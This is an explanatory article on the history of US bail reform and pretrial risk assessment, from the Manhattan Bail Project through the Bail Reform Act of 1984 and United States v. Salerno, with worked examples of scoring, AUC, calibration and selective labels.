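# Pretrial Risk Assessment and Bail Reform since the Manhattan Bail Project

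## How release is decided after an arrest and what a risk score adds

In the United States, a person arrested and booked into jail goes before a judge, usually within a day or two, and the judge decides whether to release or detain them until trial. For much of the country's history, release has depended on money bail, a sum that the accused must post or secure before release and may forfeit by not returning to court. Since 1961, when the Manhattan Bail Project began recommending release for arrested New Yorkers based on their ties to the city, reformers have tried to base the decision on a forecast of how the person will behave if released. That forecast now often comes from a risk assessment instrument, a fixed rule that turns facts about the accused into a score. The score estimates the likelihood of failure to appear (missing a required court date), of rearrest while the case is pending,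 or of both.

Most people in American jails have not been convicted. *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026) uses the Justice Department's census of jails and reports that local jails held 658,700 people at midyear 2024, of whom 450,700, or 68%, were unconvicted. This figure only approximates pretrial detention, because it includes some people held for reasons other than a pending charge and leaves out states such as Connecticut and Hawaii that run jails and prisons as one system. In 2014 the unconvicted share was 59% of a larger total, or about 440,000 people. The number of unconvicted people has therefore hardly changed in ten years, and the jail population fell because jails held fewer convicted people. The average stay for convicted and unconvicted people together was 31 days in the year to June 2024, six days longer than in 2015.

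### From arrest to arraignment

After booking, a prosecutor files charges and the accused waits for a first court appearance, which New York courts call the arraignment and other places call the first appearance or bail hearing. *The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance* (Naufal, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this hearing must usually take place within 48 hours of arrest and that, when it deals only with release, it usually lasts two to five minutes. In some counties the wait can last weeks, according to *Why People Sit in Jail for Days Before Their First Bail Hearing*, an article by The Bail Project, an advocacy group.

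A judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer attend a New York arraignment. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Arraignments*, the accused learns the charges, gets a free lawyer if unable to pay for one, and enters a plea. The prosecutor may then ask for bail or detention, and the defence lawyer may respond. Bailey Vavonese and Watkins (2025), in *Counsel at First Appearance*, report that 26 states do not require a defence lawyer at this hearing. In much of rural Texas there is often no prosecutor either, the magistrate need not be a lawyer, and a county official told them that the hearing takes about 30 seconds. In Philadelphia the accused appears by video from a police station, after one minute with the defence.

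It is not settled how much a lawyer changes the result. Bailey Vavonese and Watkins rely on a review of 14 studies that found lower bail and less detention with a lawyer. Naufal and colleagues used a stronger design than most of those studies, assigning lawyers to hearings in two Texas counties on randomly chosen days. They found smaller effects, with lower bail amounts in one county and little change in who was released.

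Judges have little information when they decide whether to release someone after an arrest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job and family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or the criminal record. The Texas magistrates whom Naufal and colleagues studied in 2020 and 2021 did not see criminal histories, though a state law passed in September 2021 has given magistrates more information.

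Judges do not seem to turn this limited information into a probability. For *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 interviewed 21 New York City judges, along with prosecutors and defence lawyers. Judges often formed an impression from the papers before the hearing began, then listened for reasons to keep or change it. When the interviewers asked what likelihood of return would justify release, one judge answered, "I have never thought about it that way." The organisation also suspected that judges take the prosecutor's request as a starting point and weigh everything else against it. General research on judgement makes this plausible, but the interviews did not measure the effect.

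New York's statute focuses on how likely a defendant is to return to court, while many other states also require judges to consider the risk of new crime. Judges have similar options under either standard. They can grant release on recognizance (ROR), in which the defendant promises to return and posts no money. They can order supervised release, which adds conditions such as check-ins, a curfew, drug tests or electronic monitoring. They can also set money bail, or order detention outright where the law allows it. A defendant who cannot pay bail goes back to jail, so the same bail order can lead to release or detention.

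### Money bail and the bondsman

Freed and Wald (1964), in *Bail in the United States*, trace bail to medieval England, where a sheriff could release a prisoner to a third party who guaranteed the prisoner's return, at first with his own body and later with his property. This worked where people seldom moved and the sheriff knew them. In America, which had an open frontier and a broad right to bail, the substitute was commercial bondsmen, who guarantee strangers' appearance in court for a fee.

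Suppose a judge sets bail at $5,000 for three people on the same charge. That is roughly the national median for a misdemeanor, according to one estimate that Naufal and colleagues cite. The first person has savings, deposits the full sum with the court, comes to every court date and gets the money back. The second pays a bondsman the usual fee of about 10%, or $500, and does not get it back even if the prosecutor drops the case a week later. The third doesn't have $500 and stays in jail. We can't tell from these facts which of the three was most likely to return to court.

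Paying the fee gives the second person little security. Under the rules in the Florida Department of Financial Services' *Bail Bonds Overview*, the bondsman may also take collateral, often from a relative who co-signs and who can lose it if the client misses court. The bondsman may send the client back to jail for any reason, and must refund the fee only if there was no proper cause.

Bondsmen operate in more than 40 states. In *All profit, no risk*, Sawyer (2022) argues that they choose customers by financial risk, turning away families who could not cover a loss even when the accused is likely to appear. Sawyer writes for the Prison Policy Initiative, which wants commercial bail abolished, and her evidence that bondsmen rarely pay forfeited bonds comes from scattered local audits and news investigations. But her point about selection does not depend on how often they pay. A bondsman with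 a lien on a client's house risks little if the client flees, and has no reason to accept a reliable client who has nothing to pledge.

### Stack v. Boyle and the purpose of bail

The U.S. Supreme Court set the rule on how high bail may go in *Stack v. Boyle* (1951). Twelve people were charged with conspiring to violate the Smith Act, a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. The trial court set bail at $50,000 each, although the offence carried at most five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government's only evidence was a record showing that four other people, convicted under the same law elsewhere, had forfeited their bail, and nothing connected those four to the twelve.

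Chief Justice Vinson, writing for the Court, held that bail exists to secure the defendant's appearance at trial. Bail set higher than an amount reasonably calculated to do that is "excessive" under the Eighth Amendment, and a court must base each defendant's bail on evidence about that defendant. The justices left the defendants to ask the trial court for a reduction rather than lowering the bail themselves. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson wrote that bail always carries some risk of flight, a calculated risk that the law accepts as a consequence of the system.

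This limits the reasons for setting a bail amount more than the amount's effects. Jackson said explicitly that a defendant has no right to bail he can afford, so an amount can be reasonable and still keep a poor person in jail. The Court's standard also excluded danger as a ground for setting bail. When Freed and Wald wrote in 1964, American judges had no authority to use pretrial bail to protect against crimes the accused might commit. Congress did not change that for federal courts generally until 1984.

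The federal rule in force at the time of *Stack* required judges to consider the offence, the weight of the evidence, and the defendant's finances and character, but it did not specify how much each should count. Judges had to decide that themselves, and Jackson conceded that they often set bail in haste. A risk assessment instrument sets the weights in advance.

### A small invented instrument

Analysts in a hypothetical county look back at 1,000 people it released and check who missed a court date. They find three facts that distinguish those people from the rest and assign points for each: two for a missed court date in the past two years, one for another pending case, and one for having no phone number where the court can reach the person. A person's total can range from zero to four.

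| Total points | People released | Missed a court date | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 1 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 2 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A risk score consists of a person's point total and the failure rate among past defendants with the same total. The judge still has to decide whether a 30% chance of a missed court date is too high.

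A separate policy rule turns the score into a release recommendation. The county might recommend ROR at zero or one point, supervised release at two or three, and detention at four. For the people in the table, detention at four points would have jailed 30 who missed a court date and 20 who did not. It would not have prevented 170 of the 200 missed dates, 100 of them by people with zero or one point. Another county could set different cutoffs for the same scores. Real rules can also depend on more than the score. In the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), the same total can lead to a recommendation of ROR for a misdemeanor charge and to "consider all options" for a violent felony.

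The judge then decides. In Dane County, the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is an override. Distinguishing the score, the recommendation and the decision matters when reading any study of these instruments. An accurate score changes nothing if judges disregard the recommendation, and a county can release many more people by changing a cutoff in its policy rule without changing any scores.

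### Base rate, AUC and calibration

The base rate is the share of the whole group that fails, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. It depends heavily on which outcome counts as failure. Among 1,891 Dane County cases, Imai and colleagues recorded a missed court date in 29.4%, new criminal activity in 27.7% and new violent criminal activity in 5.7%. When an outcome is as rare as new violence, most people with high scores will still have no such outcome on record. In a group with three times the average risk of new violence, for example, about 83 in 100 would have none.

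The AUC measures how well the score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the 200 who missed a court date has a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the 800 who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table yields 160,000 such pairs. The person who missed a date has the higher score in 94,025 of them and the same score in 38,450, so the AUC is (94,025 + 19,225) / 160,000, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

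An instrument is calibrated across groups if people with the same score fail at the same rate regardless of group. Suppose the 150 people with two points are 100 men and 50 women. If 30 of the men and 15 of the women missed a court date, the failure rate is 30% for both. If 40 men and 5 women missed one, the table would still show 30%, but the true rates would be 40% for men and 10% for women. Calibration is one of several measures of racial fairness, and it can conflict with others, as the dispute over the COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, showed.

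The failure rates printed beside a score can also become inaccurate while the score still ranks people about as well. If text-message reminders halved the failure rate at every total in the table, the AUC would fall only from 0.71 to 0.68, but every printed rate would be double the true rate. Something similar has happened with New York City's form, where a higher score is better. In the 2020 version, which ideas42 reproduces, 63 in 100 people with a total of 9 to 11 returned for every court date. The agency's March 2026 guide gives 48 in 100 for the same band.

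### Selective labels

All these measures depend on what people did after release, which courts can observe only for people they released. This gap in the data is called selective labels. For example, a man with two points who cannot pay $1,000 bail attends every hearing because guards bring him. The court's file shows no missed date, but nobody learns whether he would have come on his own.

Counting a jailed defendant as a success would train the instrument to rate people like him as reliable. The distortion can be large. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) report that about 3.8% of all defendants in some 90,000 Pennsylvania court cases failed to appear, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did. Leaving detained people out can also bias the results. If judges released the four-point defendants who had a parent in the courtroom and jailed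 the rest, a 60% failure rate among those released could understate the risk of the others. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of treating the missing outcomes, and each relied on an assumption that the data could not verify. Earlier research comparing New York judges with machine predictions had reduced the problem by using differences in how often judges release people, but it still could not observe what a particular jailed defendant would have done if released.

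## The Manhattan Bail Project, 1961 to 1964

The first bail reform of national importance in the United States began with a conversation in 1960. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Status Report* (1991), an official of New York City's Department of Correction told Louis Schweitzer that the local jails were dangerously overcrowded and held thousands of people on minor charges because they could not pay a bondsman. Schweitzer, an immigrant chemical engineer who had become a philanthropist, talked with guards and prisoners in one of the jails, then hired a staff to look for a remedy. This was the start of the Vera Foundation, now the Vera Institute of Justice, which Herbert Sturz ran as executive director.

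Bernard Botein, a senior New York appellate judge, later reported that 58,458 people spent time in jail in the city in 1962 while their cases were pending, and that the adults among them stayed for an average of 28 days. He also cited a 1958 study in which 28% of defendants could not raise bail of even $500. His figures appear in the National Conference on Bail and Criminal Justice's *Proceedings and Interim Report* (1965), which also contains Sturz's account of the project.

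Sturz's team first considered a revolving fund to bail out poor defendants. They dropped the idea because it would have kept money as the test for release. "Helping the poor to buy their freedom is no solution," Sturz said. New York judges could already grant ROR, which the city's courts then called parole, but Vera's staff found that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Sturz suspected that judges would use it more if they had verified facts about a defendant's home, family and job. The staff decided to test this in a working courtroom because forty years of critical studies had not changed the bail system.

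### A morning in the detention pens

The project opened on October 16, 1961, in the part of Manhattan's Magistrates' Court that handled felonies. The Ford Foundation gave $115,000, and New York University's law school supplied the students who did most of the work. Each morning they interviewed about 30 newly arrested people in the court's detention pens.

A student began by asking the arresting officer about the defendant's record and current charge, because some charges made a defendant ineligible. At first these included homicide, forcible rape, assault on a police officer, sexual offences against minors and narcotics offences. The project also turned away anyone who was not poor. By the end it excluded only homicide and certain narcotics charges and accepted defendants of any income, on the theory that a reliable person should not have to buy a bond merely because he could afford one.

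The interview lasted about ten minutes. The student asked where the person lived and for how long, whom he lived with and supported, where he worked, and whether he had relatives in the city. Wilson (1978), in *Final Evaluation Report*, an assessment of Philadelphia's pretrial services, lists the first screening rules from a 1963 article by Charles Ares, Anne Rankin and Sturz. There were five tests:

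- six months or more at the present address
- a current job, or a recent one held for at least six months
- contact with relatives in New York City
- no previous conviction
- ten years or more in the city

A defendant who passed one test, or partly met two, could go on to the next stage. The student then needed the defendant's written consent to check the answers with an employer, relative or friend. Most checks took less than an hour and were done by telephone or in the visitors' section of the courtroom, though a student occasionally went out to find someone. The staff then decided whether to recommend release. They gave a summary of the facts to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, who read the recommendation into the record.

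Vera sent each released defendant a letter with the time and place of his next hearing, in his own language if he did not read English, and telephoned those who could not read. It also notified relatives or employers who had promised to help. The staff asked defendants to stop at Vera's office in the courthouse on the morning of the hearing. If someone missed the hearing, the staff tried to find him, and if he had a good reason, they asked the court to restore his release.

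### Scoring one defendant

In 1964, Sturz explained the point scale using the case of Walter Layne, a 35-year-old restaurant counterman charged with felonious assault and carrying a concealed weapon. Layne's employer had promised to help get him to court, but would replace him if he was not back at work the next day.

| Factor | Layne's circumstances | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | Six months at his present address, a year at the one before | +2 |
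| Family ties | Lived with his wife and child | +2 |
| Employment | Three months in his present job, three years in the last | +2 |
| Criminal record | Three misdemeanor convictions | −1 |
| Total | | 5 |

A recommendation required at least five points, so Layne just qualified. If he had lived alone and scored nothing for family ties, he would have had only three. The charges did not affect his score, although Freed and Wald list the possible penalty and any mitigating circumstances among the factors the staff considered.

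The weights were a considered guess about what ties a person to a place. They could not have come from a table of past failures like the one in the invented county, because New York had released too few people on recognizance to supply one. By April 1964 the project itself had recorded only 15 failures, too few to show whether a steady job mattered more than a settled address.

In its early months, before it adopted the point scale, the project relied on interviewers' more subjective judgement and recommended release for fewer than 30% of the people interviewed. The figure later rose to 65%, which Sturz attributed mainly to the switch to points. In other cities too, according to the National Conference on Bail and Criminal Justice, projects that used objective points recommended more people than projects that relied on an interviewer's impression. Sturz did not say when the Manhattan project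 switched, so its first-year results may combine the two methods.

### Half the recommendations withheld

Judges might have released the same people without Vera's advice, so in the first year the staff tested whether it made a difference. They interviewed defendants, checked the facts and decided who was fit for release, then sent the court recommendations for only half of those they found fit. The other half served as the control group.

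Freed and Wald report that judges followed 59% of the recommendations and released 16% of the control group. Sturz gave the figures as 60% and 14%. The recommendation therefore led to 43 to 46 more releases for every 100 people whom the staff judged fit. That is a very large effect for a page of verified facts, and it supports Sturz's belief that judges had been setting bail partly because they lacked information.

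Judges released 59% of recommended defendants without bail, compared with 16% of the control group, so about 27% of those released on a recommendation would have been released without one. If that share stayed the same until April 1964, about 600 of the 2,195 people whom judges had by then released on Vera's advice would have been released anyway. The project kept even fewer people out of jail if any of the control group posted bail, though few could have done so while the project took only poor defendants.

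Even 16% is much higher than the rate of under 1% that Vera's staff had found in 1960. Either the people who passed the screening looked much safer than the average defendant, even to a judge who had not seen the verified facts, or judges had already begun to change their habits. After the first year, judges went from accepting 55% of recommendations to accepting 70%, and the District Attorney's office, which at first agreed with about half of them, came to agree with almost 80%.

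But the experiment did not test whether the points predicted who would return to court. Everyone in both halves had passed the screening, so comparing them shows only how judges responded to a recommendation. To learn whether people with five points returned more often than people with three, the project would have had to release some people with low scores. This is the selective labels problem, and the conference's staff recognised it in 1965. They wrote that they did "not know that defendants who fail to meet these point standards" were more likely to flee, and proposed an experiment with people accused of minor crimes.

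### Why so few people missed court

By April 8, 1964, the project had handled about 13,000 defendants. It excluded 3,000 because of their charges, interviewed 10,000 and recommended about 4,000 for release. Judges released 2,195, and 15 of them failed to appear. The 4,000 probably include the control group, since 2,195 is only 55% of that total, the lowest acceptance rate the project reported for any period.

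The failure rate of 0.7% became the project's best-known result, but it rose as the count went on.

| Count up to | Released | Failed to appear | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8, 1964 | 2,195 | 15 | 0.7% |
| May 27, 1964 | 2,630 | 24 | 0.9% |
| August 31, 1964 | 3,505 | 56 | 1.6% |

Part of the rise was inevitable, because someone released in March 1964 had hardly had time to miss a hearing by April, and a running total of this kind therefore starts too low. The project had also expanded to more serious charges and was recommending release for a larger share of the people it interviewed.

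These figures cover only people who deliberately stayed away and did not come back. Sturz said another 1.5% missed a date but returned within a few days, by themselves or with the help of Vera's staff. Some had been ill, had had a death in the family or had never received the notice. One man accused of statutory rape had married the complainant and assumed the case was over. Many later studies count everyone who missed a date, which would put the rate at about 2.5% by May 1964.

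That rate is still low, but several things besides the points could explain it. The project excluded nearly a quarter of defendants because of their charges. Judges then refused to release many of the people it recommended, presumably those who worried them most. Those they did release got letters, telephone calls and a visit from the staff if they did not turn up. Accurate prediction might have produced the 2.5% rate, but so might reminding ordinary defendants to come to court.

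Results from the federal court in Detroit make the second explanation more plausible, because judges there evidently achieved a very low failure rate without a point scale. They had released people widely on recognizance since the late 1940s, using background facts from the prosecutor's office. In 1963 they released 773 people on personal bonds, and nine (1.2%) failed to appear. Like Vera, the court notified defendants of their hearings by mail.

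Vera compared its 1.6% failure-to-appear rate with a 3% forfeiture rate on bail bonds in the same period. The two groups differed in too many ways to show that recognizance works better than money, but the figures gave no sign that it works worse. The Vera Institute of Justice later overstated the result, writing in a historical summary that people released on their promise had "twice the appearance rate" of those on bail. On the 1965 figures, people on bail failed to appear about twice as often, but the appearance rates were close, at 98.4% for people released on their promise and about 97% for those on bail.

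New arrests, which the project did not try to predict, were even rarer. Sturz knew of only 12 among the 2,630 people released by May 1964.

### Release and the verdict

Freed and Wald also tracked how the cases ended. Of the people released on a recommendation, 60% were acquitted or had their cases dismissed, compared with 23% of the control group. Among those convicted, one in six of the released group went to prison, while 96% of the control group received a jail term. Reformers took this as a sign that detention itself leads to conviction, since a person in jail cannot look for witnesses or keep a job that might impress the judge.

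The comparison is weaker than it looks because it does not include everyone in the experiment's two groups. It counts only the recommended defendants whom judges agreed to release. Botein, describing what appears to be the same result, said the other group consisted of people detained from arraignment until their cases ended. Judges probably preferred to release people against whom the evidence was weak, and those people were more likely to go free in the end whether or not they were detained before trial.

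This preference probably does not explain everything. If each half had 100 people and release had no effect on verdicts, the same number in each half should have avoided conviction. In the recommended half, judges released 59 people, of whom 60%, or about 35, were not convicted. In the control half, they released 16. If none of the other 84 posted bail, all 84 stayed in jail, and 23% of them, or about 19, were not convicted. The totals could match only if all 16 people released in the control half avoided conviction and none of the 41 people refused release in the recommended half did. This is hardly credible, so release probably did help. But the calculation is less conclusive if many people in the control half posted bail, and it gives no reliable estimate of the size of the effect. Comparing everyone in one half with everyone in the other would have given one.

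The advantage also shrank as the project grew. By April 1965 the courts had decided the cases of 3,202 people released through the project, and 48% of them had not been convicted.

### The 1964 conference and the early copies

Attorney General Robert Kennedy took up the idea before Vera had finished its work. In March 1963 he told federal prosecutors to recommend ROR when they saw no substantial risk of flight. A year later the share of federal defendants released this way had risen from 6.4% to 11.4%, and 2.5% of the roughly 6,000 people released had defaulted. In May 1964 the Justice Department and Vera held the National Conference on Bail and Criminal Justice in Washington, for which Freed and Wald wrote their handbook. More than 400 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, bondsmen and prison officials heard the Manhattan results there.

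Several cities had started projects by then, and they changed the model. Washington, D.C., considered defendants regardless of charge. Its staff recommended release in 94 of its first 367 cases, and none of the 54 people whom judges released on recognizance had missed court after three and a half months. In Des Moines, law students interviewed people through the cell door, and judges accepted 178 of their 180 recommendations. Three people failed to appear, two of whom came in a day late. St. Louis gave the task to probation officers and was more cautious. It released 71 people on their recommendation out of 1,469 felony cases in the last months of 1963.

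These reports encouraged other cities but proved little, because the samples were small and most projects had run for only a few months. With no failures among 54 people, for instance, the true failure rate could still have been 5%.

The conference's staff also reported problems. Some courts gave ROR mainly to "respectable" citizens who could have paid a bondsman, and kept poor defendants in jail. Some projects asked people about the alleged crime and disqualified anyone who refused to answer. Judges sometimes treated a missing recommendation, or even a note that the staff could not verify an address, as a reason to detain. A reliable person arrested far from home might still score badly on a scale of local ties.

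The idea nevertheless spread quickly. Wilson counts release projects in more than 60 jurisdictions by 1965 and well over 100 by 1977. By 1980 most large cities had some pretrial service modelled on Vera's, according to *The Limits of Bail Reform* (1980). Connecticut set up a statewide bail commission. The state's pretrial staff were still using an instrument called the Point Scale in 2019, when reviewers examined it for PSRAC's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2020). They asked, among other things, whether parts of the scale worsened racial disparities in detention, which the Manhattan reports hardly discussed.

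### The Bail Reform Act of 1966

Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina and colleagues introduced a bill in May 1964 to ensure that no federal defendant would be denied bail only because he was poor. After hearings, Ervin introduced a broader bill in March 1965. President Johnson signed the Bail Reform Act in 1966, the first reform of the federal bail system since 1789, as the Vera Institute of Justice's *50 Years of Innovation* notes.

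The Act created a presumption in favour of release before trial. It also allowed federal judges to set conditions other than money, such as supervision, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Petition for a Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2018). These provisions made Vera's main argument, that a judge should first ask whether a defendant's promise to return is enough, part of federal law. They did not bind state courts, where Vera had done its work. Danger was still not a ground for detention, though Congress soon made it one in the District of Columbia.

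### The routine version in 1967

New York City had already agreed to run the project itself. In January 1964 it voted $181,600 for its Office of Probation to provide the service in all five boroughs, and Vera's own operation ended that August. At first, acceptance and failure rates stayed about the same as under Vera, and by April 1965 judges had released more than 3,000 people on the probation office's recommendations.

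Vera also tested reviewing bail after the first decision. At the city's Women's House of Detention, Vera staff interviewed women who had not posted bail and asked judges to reconsider bail in about a quarter of the cases. The number of women detained there fell from 327 to 164 in six months. From June 1966 to August 1967, Vera ran a separate Manhattan Bail Reevaluation Project. *New Areas for Bail Reform* (Vera Institute of Justice, 1968) covers that project.

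*Bail and Parole Jumping in Manhattan in 1967* (Schaffer, 1970), a study for Vera itself, described the routine service much less favorably. It covered about 14,400 defendants with a hearing after arraignment in the first three months of 1967. Of these, 10,462, or 72.5%, were released at some point before their cases ended, about half of them on recognizance. Schaffer estimated failure-to-appear rates from detailed samples of 1,497 people who had missed court and 1,562 who had not.

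Judges had accepted release without money. Between 1960 and 1967, the share of accused felons released before trial rose from 45% to 55%, mainly because of release on recognizance. But judges no longer waited for the investigation that was supposed to justify it. Of the people released on recognizance, the probation office had investigated only 29% and recommended release for 17%.

| How the person obtained release | Failed to appear |
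|---|---|
| Bail bond | 4.4% |
| Cash bail | 19.4% |
| Recognizance, all cases | 15.4% |
| Recognizance, recommended by the probation office | 9.4% |
| Recognizance, investigated but not recommended | 19.3% |
| Recognizance, not investigated | 16.2% |

These figures supply some of the evidence that the original experiment could not. Judges had now released many people without a recommendation, and those people failed to appear about twice as often as people who had one, so the screening did help predict who would return. Treated as a score with two values, the recommendation has an AUC of about 0.60 for the people the office had investigated, which is only slightly better than guessing.

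Even this needs some caution because the office withheld a recommendation both when a person's ties were weak and when it could not verify them, and Schaffer could not separate the two groups. Judges also chose which of these people to release, so the rest might have done worse if released. Some people listed as not investigated may have had a report that never reached the court file.

The more serious finding was that 9.4% of recommended people failed to appear. Schaffer's count included people who missed a court date but later came back, so the fairest comparison is with Vera's broader figure of about 2.5%. Even by that measure, the rate had nearly quadrupled. He concluded that the screening separated bad risks from "not-so-bad risks" but no longer reliably identified good ones. He also found that defendants faced almost no pressure to appear unless they were clients of bondsmen. The courts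 rarely punished a missed date, and some officials cynically welcomed absences because they relieved congestion.

The low rate of missed court appearances among people released on bail bonds does not show that the threat of losing money brought them back. People who had put up cash failed to appear more often than people who had put up nothing. Bondsmen chose their clients carefully and watched them, and more than 37% of the bonds in Schaffer's study were for gambling charges. Among people with either kind of bail, those with higher amounts failed to appear more often. Schaffer recommended more investigations, bail reviews after arraignment, computerised reminders for everyone released, and firmer action against people who stayed away.

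The service got worse under the probation department. The department gave the work low priority and in 1971 completed fewer than 80% of its interviews before arraignment, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Further Work in Criminal Justice Reform* (1977). Meanwhile the number of people in the city's detention jails rose from a 1965 peak of 4,880 to 8,095 in June 1970, nearly 160% of capacity, and riots broke out that summer in the Tombs, the main detention jail. In 1973 the city asked Vera to take over again through a new agency, the forerunner of today's New York City Criminal Justice Agency.

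## The Bail Reform Act of 1984 and the forecast of danger

The Manhattan Bail Project tried to forecast whether a defendant would return to court, and the Bail Reform Act of 1966 limited federal judges to the same question. In 1984 Congress added the question of whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. A judge who expects a crime may now order preventive detention, which means jailing someone before trial because of predicted danger instead of a risk of flight. Judges had already been acting on this forecast for decades without legal authority, by setting bail that the defendant could not pay.

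### High bail as hidden detention

Freed and Wald reported in 1964 that some New York judges set high bail to "protect society," and that some Philadelphia magistrates admitted using it to break crime waves. A judge who used bail this way did not have to call the defendant dangerous, hear evidence or give reasons.

High bail often failed to keep the defendant in jail. Freed and Wald wrote that it separated only "the dangerous rich and the dangerous poor." In January 1962 a man in Denver, wanted in California for forgery, posted bail of $10,000. Police then arrested him for armed robbery, and later twice for burglary. He posted $10,000 each time, and by November 1963 he was in custody only because two other states had asked for him to be held. In the Apalachin case, a prosecution of organised-crime figures, courts set bail as high as $100,000 and every defendant raised it.

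They also described the forecast itself as hurried, unscientific and impossible to review. Courts could stop making such forecasts or make them openly, as English magistrates did when they refused bail to people likely to commit new offences. In the 1984 Act, Congress chose to have courts make them openly.

### The District of Columbia law of 1970

Release rates and crime both rose in the late 1960s, while bail reform made it harder to detain people by setting high bail. According to Sandra Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), this combination built political pressure for a lawful alternative. In 1970 Congress authorised preventive detention in the District of Columbia for people accused of non-capital crimes. The law covered listed groups, such as people charged with a violent crime who had been convicted of another in the past ten years. The judge also had to find a "substantial probability"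 that the defendant had committed the crime charged, and detention on this ground normally ended after 60 days. Prosecutors rarely used the law at first.

Attorney General John Mitchell defended the idea in a law review article, arguing that probable guilt of a recent violent crime was the best possible evidence of future danger. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, replied that nobody could predict with any confidence which defendants would offend, so the proposal relied on broad categories of charge and criminal record. He added that if two men are equally likely to commit a violent crime, it is arbitrary to jail only the one awaiting trial. Better instruments might reduce the force of Tribe's first objection, but the second would apply even if prediction were perfect.

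Between 1968 and 1984, 34 states also changed their statutes to allow detention or restrictive release conditions based on a defendant's dangerousness. Nearly every state now lets judges consider dangerousness in some form, with New York usually cited as the exception.

### The 1984 Act, step by step

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 extended preventive detention to all federal courts. The Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) describes most of the procedure.

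Under the Act, a prosecutor can seek detention for danger only if the case involves a crime of violence, an offence punishable by life imprisonment or death, a serious drug offence, or certain repeat offenders. Someone charged with petty theft normally cannot be detained on this ground, however high the forecast risk.

The court then holds a prompt hearing. The defendant may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine those who appear. Lawyers may summarise their evidence instead of calling witnesses, which makes the hearing much quicker than a trial. The judge considers the charge, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history and the seriousness of the danger.

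To order detention, the judge must find by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would "reasonably assure" other people's safety. This standard, which is high but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, sets how sure the judge must be. The Act does not specify how much risk justifies detention. A judge could be certain that a defendant has a one-in-ten chance of committing a violent crime and still not know whether the law permits detention.

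For some defendants, the judge starts from a rebuttable presumption that no release conditions will be enough. It applies when there is probable cause to believe that the person committed a drug offence carrying ten years or more, or used a gun in a violent or drug crime. It also applies to some people with a recent conviction for a serious offence committed while on pretrial release. Congress later added other charges, including terrorism offences and certain crimes against children. The defendant can respond with evidence such as a steady job or close family supervision. Appeals courts have generally held that the government must still persuade the judge, but that the judge may give the presumption some weight. In these cases Congress has in effect made the first forecast, often based on little more than the charge.

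A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal at once. The Act also forbids judges from detaining someone by setting a financial condition the person cannot meet, the practice Freed and Wald had described.

### United States v. Salerno

The case that tested the Act involved the kind of defendant whom high bail had never kept in jail. In March 1986 federal agents arrested Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors called the boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, whom they called one of its captains. At the detention hearing the government relied largely on wiretapped conversations and offered two witnesses who would link Salerno to murder conspiracies. Salerno presented character witnesses and a doctor's letter. Cafaro dismissed the recordings as "tough talk." The trial judge ordered both men detained, reasoning that a criminal organisation continues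 to operate while its leaders are on bail.

An appeals court held that the government could not jail people simply to prevent future crimes. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, six to three. The Constitution forbids punishment before conviction, but Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, first concluded that this detention was regulation, because Congress wanted to prevent crime and the measure was not excessive for that purpose. It applied to serious charges, the Speedy Trial Act limited its length, and the jail had to keep detainees apart from convicts where practicable.

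Rehnquist then weighed the government's interest in safety against the defendant's interest in liberty. He listed other people whom the state may hold without a conviction, including enemy aliens in wartime, dangerous people with mental illness, and juveniles awaiting trial. He found "nothing inherently unattainable" about predicting crime, and thought the hearing's safeguards would make the prediction more accurate. The defendants also relied on *Stack v. Boyle*, but Rehnquist read it narrowly to mean that bail must be no higher than necessary to prevent flight when flight is the government's only concern. If Congress has another compelling reason for detention, the Eighth Amendment does not require bail.

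Justice Marshall's dissent attacked the distinction between punishment and regulation. If Congress found that unemployed people commit much violent crime and that much of it happens at night, he wrote, the majority's reasoning would let it impose a curfew on everyone without a job and call it regulation. He also argued that the government would have to release a dangerous defendant whom a jury acquitted, although he would be just as dangerous as before the verdict and had already been presumed innocent. The detention must therefore have rested on the indictment, and Marshall thought an unproven accusation could not justify jailing someone for a different, future crime.

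He could also point to Cafaro's release. Cafaro had become a government informant, and before the Court took the case, prosecutors had agreed to release him on a $1 million recognizance bond. Either Cafaro's cooperation had removed the danger, or the danger had never been as certain as prosecutors claimed.

Justice Stevens, dissenting separately, accepted that the state might briefly detain someone who was virtually certain to kill. But he argued that a danger that great would justify detention whether or not a grand jury had charged the person with another crime.

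The majority had decided only that the Act was valid in at least some cases. It did not say what probability of crime justifies detention, and it left individual defendants free to challenge their own detention. According to Mayson, such challenges have been infrequent and rarely successful.

### Detention rates and the federal instrument

Rehnquist wrote that liberty is the norm and detention before trial "the carefully limited exception," but detention is now the usual outcome in federal court. Before 1984, about 24% of federal defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. By 2010 at least 64% did, and 76% spent some time in detention. The Act cannot account for all of this rise, since immigration prosecutions also grew greatly over the period and many defendants in those cases are detained as flight risks.

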